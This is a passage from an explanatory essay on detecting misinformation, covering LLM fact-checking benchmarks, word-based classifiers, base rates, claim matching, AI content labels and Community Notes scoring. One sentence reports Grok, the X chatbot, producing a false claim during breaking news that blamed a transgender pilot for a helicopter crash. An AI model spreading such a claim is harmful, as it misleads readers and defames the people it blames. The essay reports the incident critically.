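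Larger models with better search do well on the simpler measure of how often their verdicts are right. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on six collections with and without web search. They also trained OpenFC, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to decide when to search, which pages to open and when to stop.

| Collection | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with search | OpenFC with search |
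|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (real claims from the web) | 53.4% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| QuanTemp++ (numbers and dates) | 44.1% | 65.2% | 86.9% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 79.3% | 79.3% | 89.9% |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims on many subjects) | 51.3% | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 48.6% | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| HealthFC (health) | 61.5% | 55.9% | 57.3% |

About 61 percent of the AVeriTeC claims used here are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have been more accurate than GPT-5.4 was without search. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nearly 24 points, but it did not help with scientific claims and made the results slightly worse for climate and health. Flaws in the tests may partly explain this. The labels in Climate-FEVER, for instance, come from particular Wikipedia passages, so a model that finds other evidence may reach a reasonable verdict and still be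 marked wrong.

OpenFC's results are some evidence against the idea that fact-checking requires something close to general AI. OpenFC is a small model that nobody would call generally intelligent. Its big leads are on numbers and science, where it had trained on claims from the same collections, but it also roughly matched GPT-5.4 on the three collections it had not trained on. For claims like these, modest reasoning ability and web access seem to do about as well as a much more capable model.

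Chen and colleagues' SkillCheck, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached a similar 76.9 percent on AVeriTeC. None of these systems is good at the rarer labels. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all four labels, was about 48 percent for SkillCheck and for GPT-5.4 with search, and 52 percent for OpenFC. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports a winning score of 0.5455 in a separate contest for claims that combine text with an image.

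Such different systems may score similarly partly because they all depend on the evidence they can find. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the evidence systems had retrieved with the reference evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. This suggests that finding evidence is a bigger obstacle than reasoning about it, but it doesn't completely separate the two, because the people who chose the reference evidence had already worked out the answer and so had done part of the reasoning.

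One comparison of language models with human readers is less informative than it looks. Wojtczak and colleagues gave posts from the MuMiN collection to four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and to a panel of 18 students. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, labeled 67.2 percent of the posts correctly, and the panel 70.1 percent. The paper also reports 72.1 percent for GPT-4 Turbo when it was told to reason step by step, which conflicts with the paper's summary. All four models are old, and they had no web search.

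The published scores are consistent with a set of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation. If so, a program that called every post misinformation would have scored 72.1 percent, higher than the panel and at least as high as every model. The researchers had also chosen the panel partly for its members' success at labeling these posts, and the students were not professional fact-checkers. So the study does not show how close models are to a careful fact-checker. The gap was wider on questions about a post author's intent and how others would perceive the post. GPT-4 Turbo gave the panel's answer to these 23.8 percent of the time, while individual panelists did so about 60 percent of the time. These figures measure only agreement with the panel, not whether the answers were right.

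### Claims that someone has already checked

Much of the misinformation on a platform is old. If a fact-checker has already judged a rumor, a program only has to recognize it and repeat the verdict. This is much easier than judging a new claim, and test scores often combine the two tasks.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the website PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire." Standard models without outside sources had macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with search and almost never cited a page.

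The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and the best score rose to 0.90. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search tool placed the right summary among the top six for 98 percent of the claims. The models therefore mostly had to match a claim to its article and copy the verdict. That is useful for recurring rumors, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can judge a claim for itself. Ordinary web search can provide the same help, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking in 46 percent of its answers.

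Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by blocking fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim. They applied these rules to the agents that used the researchers' own search tool, including OpenFC. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's search, so some of its 77 percent may come from verdicts it found through search.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) separates two ways a test can give a model knowledge of the future. The model may retrieve evidence from after the claim, or it may have learned the outcome during training. A model that today judges a rumor from April 2020 might be reasoning from what people could have known that month, or it might be drawing on training data about the rest of the pandemic. Restricting the search to earlier pages reduced the problem but did not remove it, since a model can still use what it learned in training.

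Results on later claims suggest that hindsight matters. Chen and colleagues took 199 claims from fact-checks published since November 2023, just after GPT-4o's training data ended, and let SkillCheck search only for pages older than the claim. With GPT-4o, its accuracy fell from 74.8 percent on the older claims in AVeriTeC to 60.1 percent on the later ones. With GPT-4o mini, it fell from 74.2 to 46.7 percent. It fell least, from 69.1 to 62.9 percent, with Qwen3.5, a newer model that may have seen some of these stories in training. These drops are consistent with the idea that memory helped on the older claims, but the later set also included images and used somewhat different labels.

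*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) avoids earlier verdicts. Its test contains 1,913 Japanese claims taken from language models' answers to 85 questions, and three people checked each claim from scratch. Six models began to differ once they had to find the evidence themselves. The truth of some claims, such as who is prime minister, depends on the date, but only some of the models adjusted their verdicts when told which date to use.

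Breaking news is probably the hardest case. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, says in Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) that AI can be very helpful with "well debunked conspiracy theories or often repeated myths." But during one breaking story, Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced the false claim that a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash. Web search helps only once somebody has published reliable information, and in the first hours rumors may outnumber reliable reports.

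Glauser also cites a study of posts that X users had judged misleading through Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate notes on posts. Grok and another AI system, Perplexity, labeled 21 to 28 percent of these posts true. The notes can be wrong too, so these disagreements are not necessarily errors.

### Marcus's proposal

Gary Marcus had argued that language models would need help of this kind. In *AI Is Terrible at Detecting Misinformation. It Doesn’t Have to Be* (Nautilus, 2022), published three days before ChatGPT's release, he described a language model as a function that turns one sequence of words into another, and wrote that predicting text "has little to do with verifying text." Meta's model Galactica had just written a convincing account of a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. No such study existed, and Galactica wasn't designed to check whether one did.

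He proposed adding three kinds of tools from older AI research: databases of facts, such as who said what and when; methods for searching the web; and reasoning tools, which could also infer what a text implies but doesn't state.

Current systems closely match the part about search. GPT-5.4's jump from 53 to 77 percent on AVeriTeC also supports his view that a language model on its own is a poor fact-checker, even if it is far more capable than the models he was writing about. The database that DeVerna and colleagues built resembles the fact databases he wanted, but it holds summaries in ordinary English rather than facts in a formal language.

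The reasoning has mostly come from the language models themselves. In OpenFC and SkillCheck, the model chooses what to look up, compares the sources and reaches the verdict without a separate logic program. Language models can also infer much of what a text implies, as the experiments on misleading messages showed. Marcus was right that models needed to look things up, but these systems give less support to his view that the reasoning would have to come from classical AI.

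### Whether current models are close to general AI

Most of these tests used models well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores probably understate what is now possible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon," the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

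Although many fact-checks would take a person much less than 27 hours, METR's tasks are largely about software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. A fact-checker often has neither a clear question nor an answer key, and a system that succeeds half the time would be a poor judge of truth. Current models clearly approach or exceed human ability in some fields, and they can discuss nearly any subject, but METR's results don't establish that they reason as well as people across nearly all subjects, as general AI would.

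If they do, or soon will, premise 3 could be true but no longer a barrier, because platforms could buy the general intelligence that fact-checking requires.

DeVerna and colleagues doubt that models will become good at fact-checking just by becoming more generally intelligent. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the small benefit they found from reasoning may not hold for newer ones. Their main reason doesn't depend on the model, though. They found that the models mostly lacked the right information, and more intelligence does not supply it. For example, even a very intelligent person with no access to news could not tell you whether a bridge collapsed this morning.

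The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of premise 3. A general detector needs access to knowledge on any subject, but much of it can come from the web rather than the model. It also needs enough reasoning to ask good questions and to recognize when the evidence is too weak. A small model that has learned to search can do this for many ordinary claims. Hard cases, such as a new rumor without counter-evidence, take more judgment and often require phoning a source.

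### Cost and delay

Checking claims this way costs much less than paying a person but much more than running a spam filter. Chen and colleagues estimated that SkillCheck cost $0.0043 per claim with GPT-4o mini and $0.0703 with GPT-4o, not counting search fees. Each check took a little over 50 seconds. If a platform received 100 million posts a day with one checkable claim each, the language model alone would cost $430,000 a day at the lower price and about $7 million at the higher one.

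Running an open model on the platform's own hardware is also hard to scale. The winning system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest averaged 54 seconds per claim. At that speed, one graphics processor could check about 1,600 claims a day, and checking 100 million a day would take about 62,000 processors. The fastest entry took 7 seconds per claim but scored 20.5 percent, compared with the winner's 33.2 percent.

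A one-minute delay would matter little for a rumor that circulates for weeks, but it would matter more if the platform wanted to check every post before anyone saw it. A platform of that size would probably reserve full checks for a small share of posts, and it would need a way to choose them that takes much less computation.

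## What detectors can do without understanding the content

Premise 4 is that no narrower substitute for understanding works in the general case. Narrower methods are attractive because they take so little computation. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) built a word-based classifier that scored about 3,000 news articles a second on one ordinary computer. At that speed, four computers could score a billion articles a day, while the winning system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest needed almost a minute for a single claim.

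Simple methods rely on signals that tend to accompany misinformation, such as a certain writing style, a disreputable source, an unusual pattern of sharing, or a resemblance to a claim that fact-checkers have already rejected. These methods don't have to work out what a post will lead readers to believe or whether that belief is true.

### Wording

Verma's classifier takes in only the text of an article and processes it in four steps:

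1. It counts each word and two-word phrase.
2. It gives each of these terms a value, x = (1 + ln n) × (1 + ln((1 + N)/(1 + m))), where n is how often the term appears in this article, N is the number of training articles, and m is how many of them contain the term. Terms that are frequent here but rare elsewhere get high values. The program then scales the values so that long articles don't score higher just for being long.
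3. It multiplies each value by a weight learned from articles labeled real or fake, and adds up the results.
4. It flags the article as fake if the total is above a threshold.

A true report and a false one that use the same words and phrases equally often get the same score.

Verma trained a classifier on a popular dataset of about 21,000 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,000 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The classifier's F1 was 0.99 on articles held back from training, and published studies often report similar scores. But the name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2 percent of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. The dataset's subject labels also differed between the two groups, so a program given only those labels got a perfect score.

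Removing these clues, along with duplicate articles, lowered the F1 of a similar model only from 0.994 to 0.981. The two groups still differed in house style. "Said" and the names of weekdays indicated a Reuters article, while "video" and "featured image" indicated one from the websites. Even after Verma deleted the thousand most predictive words, F1 was 0.93.

Verma then tested the classifier on other material, and did the same with DistilBERT, a small neural language model trained on the same articles. AUC again measures how well a model ranks the items, and guessing scores 0.5.

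| Test material | F1, word-based | AUC, word-based | AUC, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random articles from the dataset | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Articles from later dates | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Articles on new topics | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Political claims rated by PolitiFact | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The models performed almost as well on articles with later dates because the publishers' house styles hardly changed over the period. Much of the drop in F1 on new topics occurred because only 12 percent of those articles were fake, compared with 46 percent in the random test. On the PolitiFact claims, both models were less accurate than a program that labeled every claim true. The claims averaged 18 words and the articles about 415, so the difference in format may explain some of the failure.

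DistilBERT can use word order and context, but this did not help on new topics, where it flagged nearly everything as fake and its F1 fell to 0.26. It had scored 0.9995 on articles from the training topics, so its developers would have had no warning. Verma argues that a model could do as well in training by recognizing Reuters' style as by recognizing truth, and that style is much easier to learn.

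A better dataset would include true and false articles from the same publishers, but it could not solve the problem completely. The sentence "The bridge is closed" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, so a detector cannot determine whether it is true from the wording alone.

More varied training data helps detectors handle unfamiliar publishers. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) trained a small neural model on articles from many publishers between 2017 and 2022, labelling each article by its publisher's rating. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification, the model scored 0.46 on familiar kinds of articles, 0.38 on new topics and 0.37 on new publishers. When the researchers trained it on only the most prolific publisher in each category, the drop on new publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5.

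The model worked well on COVID-19, a new event, apparently because established publishers covered the pandemic in their usual style. It did much worse across political lines, scoring only 0.19 on right-leaning publishers after training on left-leaning and centrist ones. In a separate analysis, it correctly classified about 93 percent of articles from reliable centrist publishers but 79 percent from reliable right-leaning ones. A platform that used it would wrongly flag articles from reliable right-leaning publishers about three times as often as those from reliable centrist ones.

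Large language models also do better on some topics than others. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) found that Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.1 were less accurate on news about COVID-19 and public health than on news about AI and technology.

### News text and users' own posts

Many posts in social media datasets are headlines or other news text. In *Rethinking Misinformation Detection* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, Belanger argues that this hides how poorly detectors do on what users write themselves. To test this, Belanger collected 516 claims from news text and 516 from users' own posts, mostly on Bluesky and Truth Social. Half of each set was true, and the claims covered health, politics and war. Six open language models judged the claims without looking anything up. Belanger also trained three smaller classifiers from the BERT family.

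The language models wrongly flagged 32 percent of the true claims in users' posts and 27 percent of those in news text. The BERT classifiers wrongly flagged 28 percent in users' posts and 17 percent in news text. They also missed more of the falsehoods in news text (27 percent) than in users' posts (23 percent). Belanger suggests that the BERT classifiers had learned to treat journalistic writing as a sign of credibility, which fits Verma's finding about Reuters.

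The gap varied by topic. When the prompt included a few labeled examples, the language models' estimated accuracy on health claims was 88 percent for news text and 77 percent for users' posts. For political claims, they did slightly better on users' posts than on news text. This is good evidence that researchers should report the two kinds of text separately, but not that accuracy collapses on users' posts in general. Belanger tested only English claims and models with at most 70 billion parameters, and excluded claims that fact-checkers had rated partly true. The results may therefore be weak evidence about today's largest models, or about the ambiguous posts that platforms have to deal with.

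### Ratings of sources

A program can read the web address in a post's link and look up a score for the publisher instead of judging the post itself. The score may come from people who have reviewed the publisher's record, or from another program that has analyzed many of the publisher's articles and facts about its site. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that this takes much less computation than classifying every article, but it may fail when a publisher is unknown, ambiguous or changing. It also can't help with a post that has no link.

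A rating summarizes a publisher's usual reliability, so it will be wrong about exceptions. It would have let through the Chicago Tribune's story about the doctor who died after a vaccination, however readers interpreted it. It would also have marked down WorldNetDaily's accurate reports along with its misleading ones.

Language models may use reputations without being asked to. In Verhoeven and colleagues' study, a DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0.52 on a sample where the small trained model scored 0.41. Its written reasoning often mentioned how reliable the publishers and people quoted in an article were. Because the labels were based on ratings of the publishers, a model that recognized a publisher could get the right answer without judging the article.

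### Patterns of spread and account behavior

Other detectors use a record of who shared a post, when, and from whom. The program usually represents this as a network, with accounts as points and shares as lines between them. It may calculate how quickly and how far the post traveled, or use a neural network that repeatedly combines each point's data with its neighbors' data. It can then score the post without needing its text.

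Verma cites research that false news tends to spread faster and more widely than true news. But true stories can spread widely too, as the Tribune's did. A new post also has no pattern of spread yet, and by the time the pattern is clear, many people may have seen the post. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, warn that data about spread are noisy and incomplete, especially when a platform wants to catch a story early.

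Gong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, write that existing detectors struggle with new stories because they learn patterns specific to past events and subjects. The researchers weighted training examples differently to reduce this bias, and adjusted how their program learned from the structure of each story's spread. These changes improved results on subjects absent from the training data.

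Other programs look for the coordinated behavior typical of fake accounts. TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026). But fans of a band also post the same message at the same time, and these programs can miss a person who sincerely believes a false claim, because that person behaves like any other user.

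### Matching posts to debunked claims

Matching is useful when a false claim keeps coming back. The program compares a new post with a database of claims that fact-checkers have already rejected:

1. A language model turns each debunked claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The model does the same for the new post.
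3. The program calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.
4. If the highest similarity is above a chosen threshold, the program attaches the existing fact-check or sends the post to a reviewer.

The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose the debunked claim is "Vaccines contain microchips." The post "They're putting trackers in the jab" might get a similarity score of 0.82, and "No, vaccines do not contain microchips" might get 0.93 (these scores are invented but plausible). A threshold of 0.8 catches both posts, and a threshold of 0.9 catches only the correction. No threshold catches only the rumor, because the correction shares more words with the claim. The program therefore needs another step to check whether the post agrees with the claim, which is the stance detection task from the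 Fake News Challenge.

A program can find copies of an image by calculating a short digital fingerprint, which changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and counting how many digits differ between two fingerprints. Image embeddings can find looser matches, such as cropped copies. But a matching image doesn't show that a post is false. If a platform attached a warning to every copy of the old Dubai airport video, it would also warn people about posts that described the video correctly, so it has to match the false caption as well.

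DeVerna and colleagues' search tool almost always found the right PolitiFact summary, but real posts are probably harder to match. The researchers used the claims PolitiFact had checked as search queries, rather than users' paraphrases of them. And if nobody has checked a claim, it has no matching summary.

Claim matching still depends on human understanding, because a person had to understand and investigate the claim before the program could recognize it again. Source ratings that people compile from a publisher's record also depend on human understanding.

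### Machine-written content and AI labels

Programs that detect AI-generated content determine whether AI produced a post, not whether the post is true. Schuster and colleagues tested whether a detector could also learn to identify false statements, using Grover, a neural model that can both write news text and detect machine-written text. In one experiment, Grover added a sentence to CNN articles, and people labeled each addition true or false. After training on examples, the detector classified 71 percent of the additions correctly. Always choosing the more common label would have been right for 51 percent, and a program that looked only at the length of the addition got 56 percent.

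In another experiment, the researchers changed the meaning of New York Times articles by removing some instances of "not" or "no" and adding others elsewhere. The detector was right only 53 percent of the time with two changes, and 65 percent with six or ten.

The same detector was much better at telling machine-written text from human writing. After training on examples from the same generator, it was 83 to 95 percent accurate, even when a single sentence in an article was machine-written. Schuster and colleagues explain that people's style may change when they lie, but a language model writes in much the same style whether its statements are true or false.

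Checking outside information seemed to matter more than judging style. A volunteer who judged the additions to the CNN articles without looking anything up had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. Another volunteer, who could use outside sources, reached 0.84. The comparison is rough because it involved only two people and about 100 examples. The software is also old, but the distinction between judging style and checking outside information has become more important as more people use AI to write honest posts.

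A post can mislead without AI. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) describes a real video of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, which someone had edited to repeat a moment and suggest inappropriate behavior. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, agreed that the video did not break the manipulated media rule then in force, because nobody had used AI to alter it.

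The main platforms expanded their AI labels in late 2026. Facebook requires users to label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. On December 2 it announced that it would stop recommending such posts if it detected AI and the creator had not disclosed it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Creators can make a post eligible again by adding the label, or ask for a review if they think Facebook made a mistake. Realistic AI content is still allowed if it has a label, and images with minimal edits don't need one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

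X is developing labels that describe how someone used AI in a post and why X's system flagged the post, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*. The labels should help creators dispute false positives, and X can use the creators' feedback to train the system.

TikTok also requires labels on realistic AI content. 黃 reports that TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion videos by October 2026, using creators' disclosures, invisible watermarks and content credentials, which are attached records of a file's origin. In November it launched a tool that lets users check for AI content, but the tool covers only material made with apps from TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, according to *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026).

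A reader can learn from these labels that a picture of a flood is probably not a photograph, which is useful if the post presents it as one. But an architect's AI-generated image of a planned bridge may have the same label without misleading anyone. In 29 days of October 2024, Facebook users saw AI labels on more than 360 million items, far too many to treat the label as a warning that something is false. A missing label doesn't show that an item is authentic, because the creator may not have disclosed the use of AI and the platform may not have detected it. The old Dubai video would correctly have no AI label despite its false caption.

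### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if misinformation is rare. The share of all posts that are misinformation, before any detector has looked, is called the base rate. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, which is the share of other posts that the detector wrongly flags, precision is:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose users publish a billion posts a day, or about 700,000 a minute. *SoK* (2023), a review of detection research, gives a similar rate for popular platforms, "hundreds of thousands" a minute. Suppose also that 0.1 percent of the posts are misinformation, and that the detector has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate.

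Suppose 1 million of a platform's 1 billion posts are misinformation, and a detector flags 900,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999 million, or about 10 million posts. Its precision is 0.9/10.9, or about 8 percent, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

Raising recall to 100 percent would increase precision only to 9 percent. The false-positive rate matters much more. It would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, or one harmless post in 1,100, for half of the flags to be correct, and to 0.01 percent for nine in ten to be correct.

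The same formula shows what the detectors described earlier would achieve if they kept their measured error rates at a base rate of 0.1 percent:

| Detector and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma's word-based model, random articles | 98.8% | 0.6% | 15% |
| The same model, new topics | 95.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Belanger's BERT classifiers, users' posts | 77.1% | 27.8% | 0.3% |

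These figures are only illustrative. Most posts on a platform are things like birthday greetings and holiday photos, which should be easier to clear than the factual claims Belanger chose. But the table shows why an F1 of 0.99 on a dataset that is half fake is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a platform.

The base rate is also an assumption. A platform can raise it by running the detector on a narrower set of posts, such as those users have reported. If 1 percent of the reported posts were misinformation, the detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would have a precision of about 48 percent.

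### Ranking posts for human review

A detector with 8 percent precision would be unacceptable if the platform automatically deleted every post it flagged, but it is much more useful if people review the flagged posts first. If reviewers can read 100,000 posts a day, they would find about 100 pieces of misinformation by choosing posts at random from the whole platform, and about 8,300 by choosing at random from the detector's flags.

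The platform can do better by sorting posts by score and having reviewers start at the top. The exact threshold then matters less than whether misinformation tends to rank above other posts. In Verma's test on new topics, DistilBERT flagged nearly everything, but its AUC was still 0.97. The fake articles mostly ranked above the real ones, so a sorted list could have been useful. On the PolitiFact claims, however, the ranking was little better than chance.

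A platform can also use likely reach to decide which posts to review first. Suppose one post has a 20 percent chance of being misinformation and will probably get a million views, while another has a 90 percent chance and will get 500. Multiplying probability by views gives 200,000 for the first and 450 for the second, so reviewers should see the first one sooner. Severity also matters, since a false cure for cancer is worse than a false rumor about a footballer.

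A cheap classifier can also select posts for a more expensive program to check. At SkillCheck's lower price of $0.0043 a claim, checking one claim in each of the 10.9 million flagged posts would cost about $47,000 a day, compared with $4.3 million for all one billion posts. The expensive program would not check the 100,000 misinformation posts that the classifier missed.

### Blatant falsehoods and adaptation

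The neurologist Steven Novella made the best case for these methods in *AI and Fake News*, arguing against Marcus and Davis that stopping blatant fabrications helps even if subtler deception gets through. He expected the software to improve and gradually catch less obvious lies. He also pointed out that platforms can recommend a post less, deny it advertising money or add a warning instead of removing it. Their algorithms already choose what people see, so he saw giving more weight to accuracy as quality control rather than censorship.

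Detectors that don't understand content work best on repeated falsehoods, because matching can catch a rumor that has circulated before. Wrongly recommending a post less often does less harm than wrongly deleting it.

But even a blatant falsehood can be hard to detect if it is new. A made-up quotation about a bridge that collapsed this morning may be crude, but no fact-checker has had time to reject it. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) found that existing detectors were substantially less accurate on recent news than on three older datasets. Three models also returned an answer of insufficient information for 33 to 50 percent of the recent items. Detectors that used outside knowledge generally did better.

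People who spread misinformation can also change how they present it. *MANTIS* (2026) altered the presentation of news from the Chinese platform Weibo and tested four language models on it. The models' average F1 was 69 percent on the original news. It fell to 52 percent after changes to style, 51 percent after changes to emotional tone, and 46 percent after changes to features related to how the news spreads. The experiment shows that the models are vulnerable to such changes, but it doesn't measure how often real propagandists exploit this.

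There is some evidence that unreliable websites imitate reliable ones. Verhoeven and colleagues removed one type of unreliable publisher from the training data and tested the model on that type. The score hardly changed for conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, but fell from 0.43 to 0.23 for sites labeled "questionable sources". The researchers suggest that questionable sources try to look like reliable news, while conspiracy sites tend to cover different topics.

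Novella expected this kind of arms race and thought that programmers could stay ahead, as Google had with people who tried to manipulate its search results. Google's example is only partly reassuring for social platforms. A search engine can succeed by ranking a few well-established sites at the top and unknown ones far down, but a social platform cannot treat every unknown user as suspicious, because most are honest people talking to their friends.

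Combining the methods helps, since one may catch a post that another misses. But they can all miss a new false claim that an ordinary user with no history of false posts makes in plain language, without a link. The wording is unremarkable, there is no publisher to rate, nobody has shared the post yet, and no fact-check matches it. Such posts are part of the general case, and premise 4 is true of them. Novella's own plan had people do the final review where necessary, so the hardest posts would go to someone who could understand them.

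## How platforms find and correct misinformation in practice

As of the end of 2026, platforms use software to find suspicious posts, reuse earlier verdicts and, increasingly, draft corrections. People still decide whether most corrections appear. On Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads, these people are professional fact-checkers in much of the world and volunteers in the United States. On X, they are volunteers everywhere.

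| System | Who notices a post | Who judges it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's removal policy | Meta and outside partners | Meta, with advice from experts | Meta deletes it |
| Meta's fact-checking program (outside the US) | Fact-checkers, then software that finds copies | Professional fact-checkers | It gets a label and may reach fewer people |
| Meta's notes (US) | Users | Volunteer raters | It gets a note and keeps its reach |
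| X's Community Notes | Users | Volunteer raters | It gets a note |

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube have piloted features like X's. TikTok also removes fake accounts in bulk and labels AI-made videos, and neither task requires judging whether a post is true.

### Meta's change of system

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its professional fact-checking program in the United States and introducing notes written by users. The fact-checking program continues elsewhere. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, fact-checkers prioritize claims that are "timely, trending and consequential." If they rate a post false, altered or partly false, Meta adds a notice and may recommend the post less or refuse to run it as an advertisement. Fact-checkers do not rate opinions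 or politicians' speech.

Meta lets American users propose a note on any public post that isn't an advertisement, including a politician's opinion. They must be over 18, have an account more than six months old, and link to a source. A published note appears with the post but has no other consequences for the post or its author. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes. Its *Community Notes PAO* describes notes as separate from this kind of moderation.

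Meta published roughly 50,000 Community Notes in the United States in about a year and a half, while 49.34 million pieces of content received fact-checking labels in the EU in 2025 (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). The EU is a bigger market, but Mündges thinks the main reason for the gap is that matching software extends fact-checkers' labels to copies. A note belongs to one post, so when someone uploads the same video again, a volunteer has to write a new note and others have to rate it. Neither total measures how often the labels or notes were right.

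A Meta spokesperson said that on a given day the company puts notes on twice as many posts as its American fact-checking program used to label (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*). Fifty thousand notes in 18 months is about 90 a day, while the EU labels come to about 135,000 a day. Meta's comparison may therefore exclude the copies that software labeled.

Volunteers also choose different posts to check than professional fact-checkers do. Mantzarlis looked at Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0 percent of them, compared with 20.5 percent on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. AFP traced the fraud claims to satire, another case of a joke losing its context. AFP's choices are not a random sample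 of misinformation, and Meta replied that its program was still new. But volunteers can write many notes without covering the claims professionals consider important.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that Meta hopes the notes will eventually replace fact-checking but has given no date. During the test, fact-checkers will continue their work and the public will not see the notes. Mündges objects that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

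### How Community Notes scores a note

Meta built its system on the published code of X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor writes a short note explaining what is wrong with a post. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so X uses a method called bridging to find notes approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

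The core of the program predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

- μ is a global mean, the starting point for every rating.
- iᵤ is the rater's generosity.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- iₙ is the note's own term. It measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoints would predict.

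Nobody tells the program what the raters' politics are. It finds the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, y, by minimizing this total:

Σ(y − predicted rating)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The second and third parts are penalties that keep the values close to zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. Laprevotte reports that X repeats the calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting scale closely matches left-right politics on X. It might not match politics in another country. An expert told the Oversight Board that if contributors there were divided mainly over a soccer star, the program would learn that division instead.

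To appear publicly, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it has to pass some further checks. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and each has a viewpoint of −1 or +1. Two notes receive 20 ratings each, of which 18 are "helpful" and two are "not helpful." Without the penalties, their values would be:

| | "Helpful" ratings from the −1 side | "Helpful" ratings from the +1 side | iₙ | fₙ |
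|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Note B | 0 of 2 | 18 of 18 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Note A's average rating is 0.9 on each side, which is 0.2 + 0.7. For Note B, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the side that liked it and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the other. Both notes have 90 percent approval, but only A qualifies because the program attributes much of B's support to its viewpoint.

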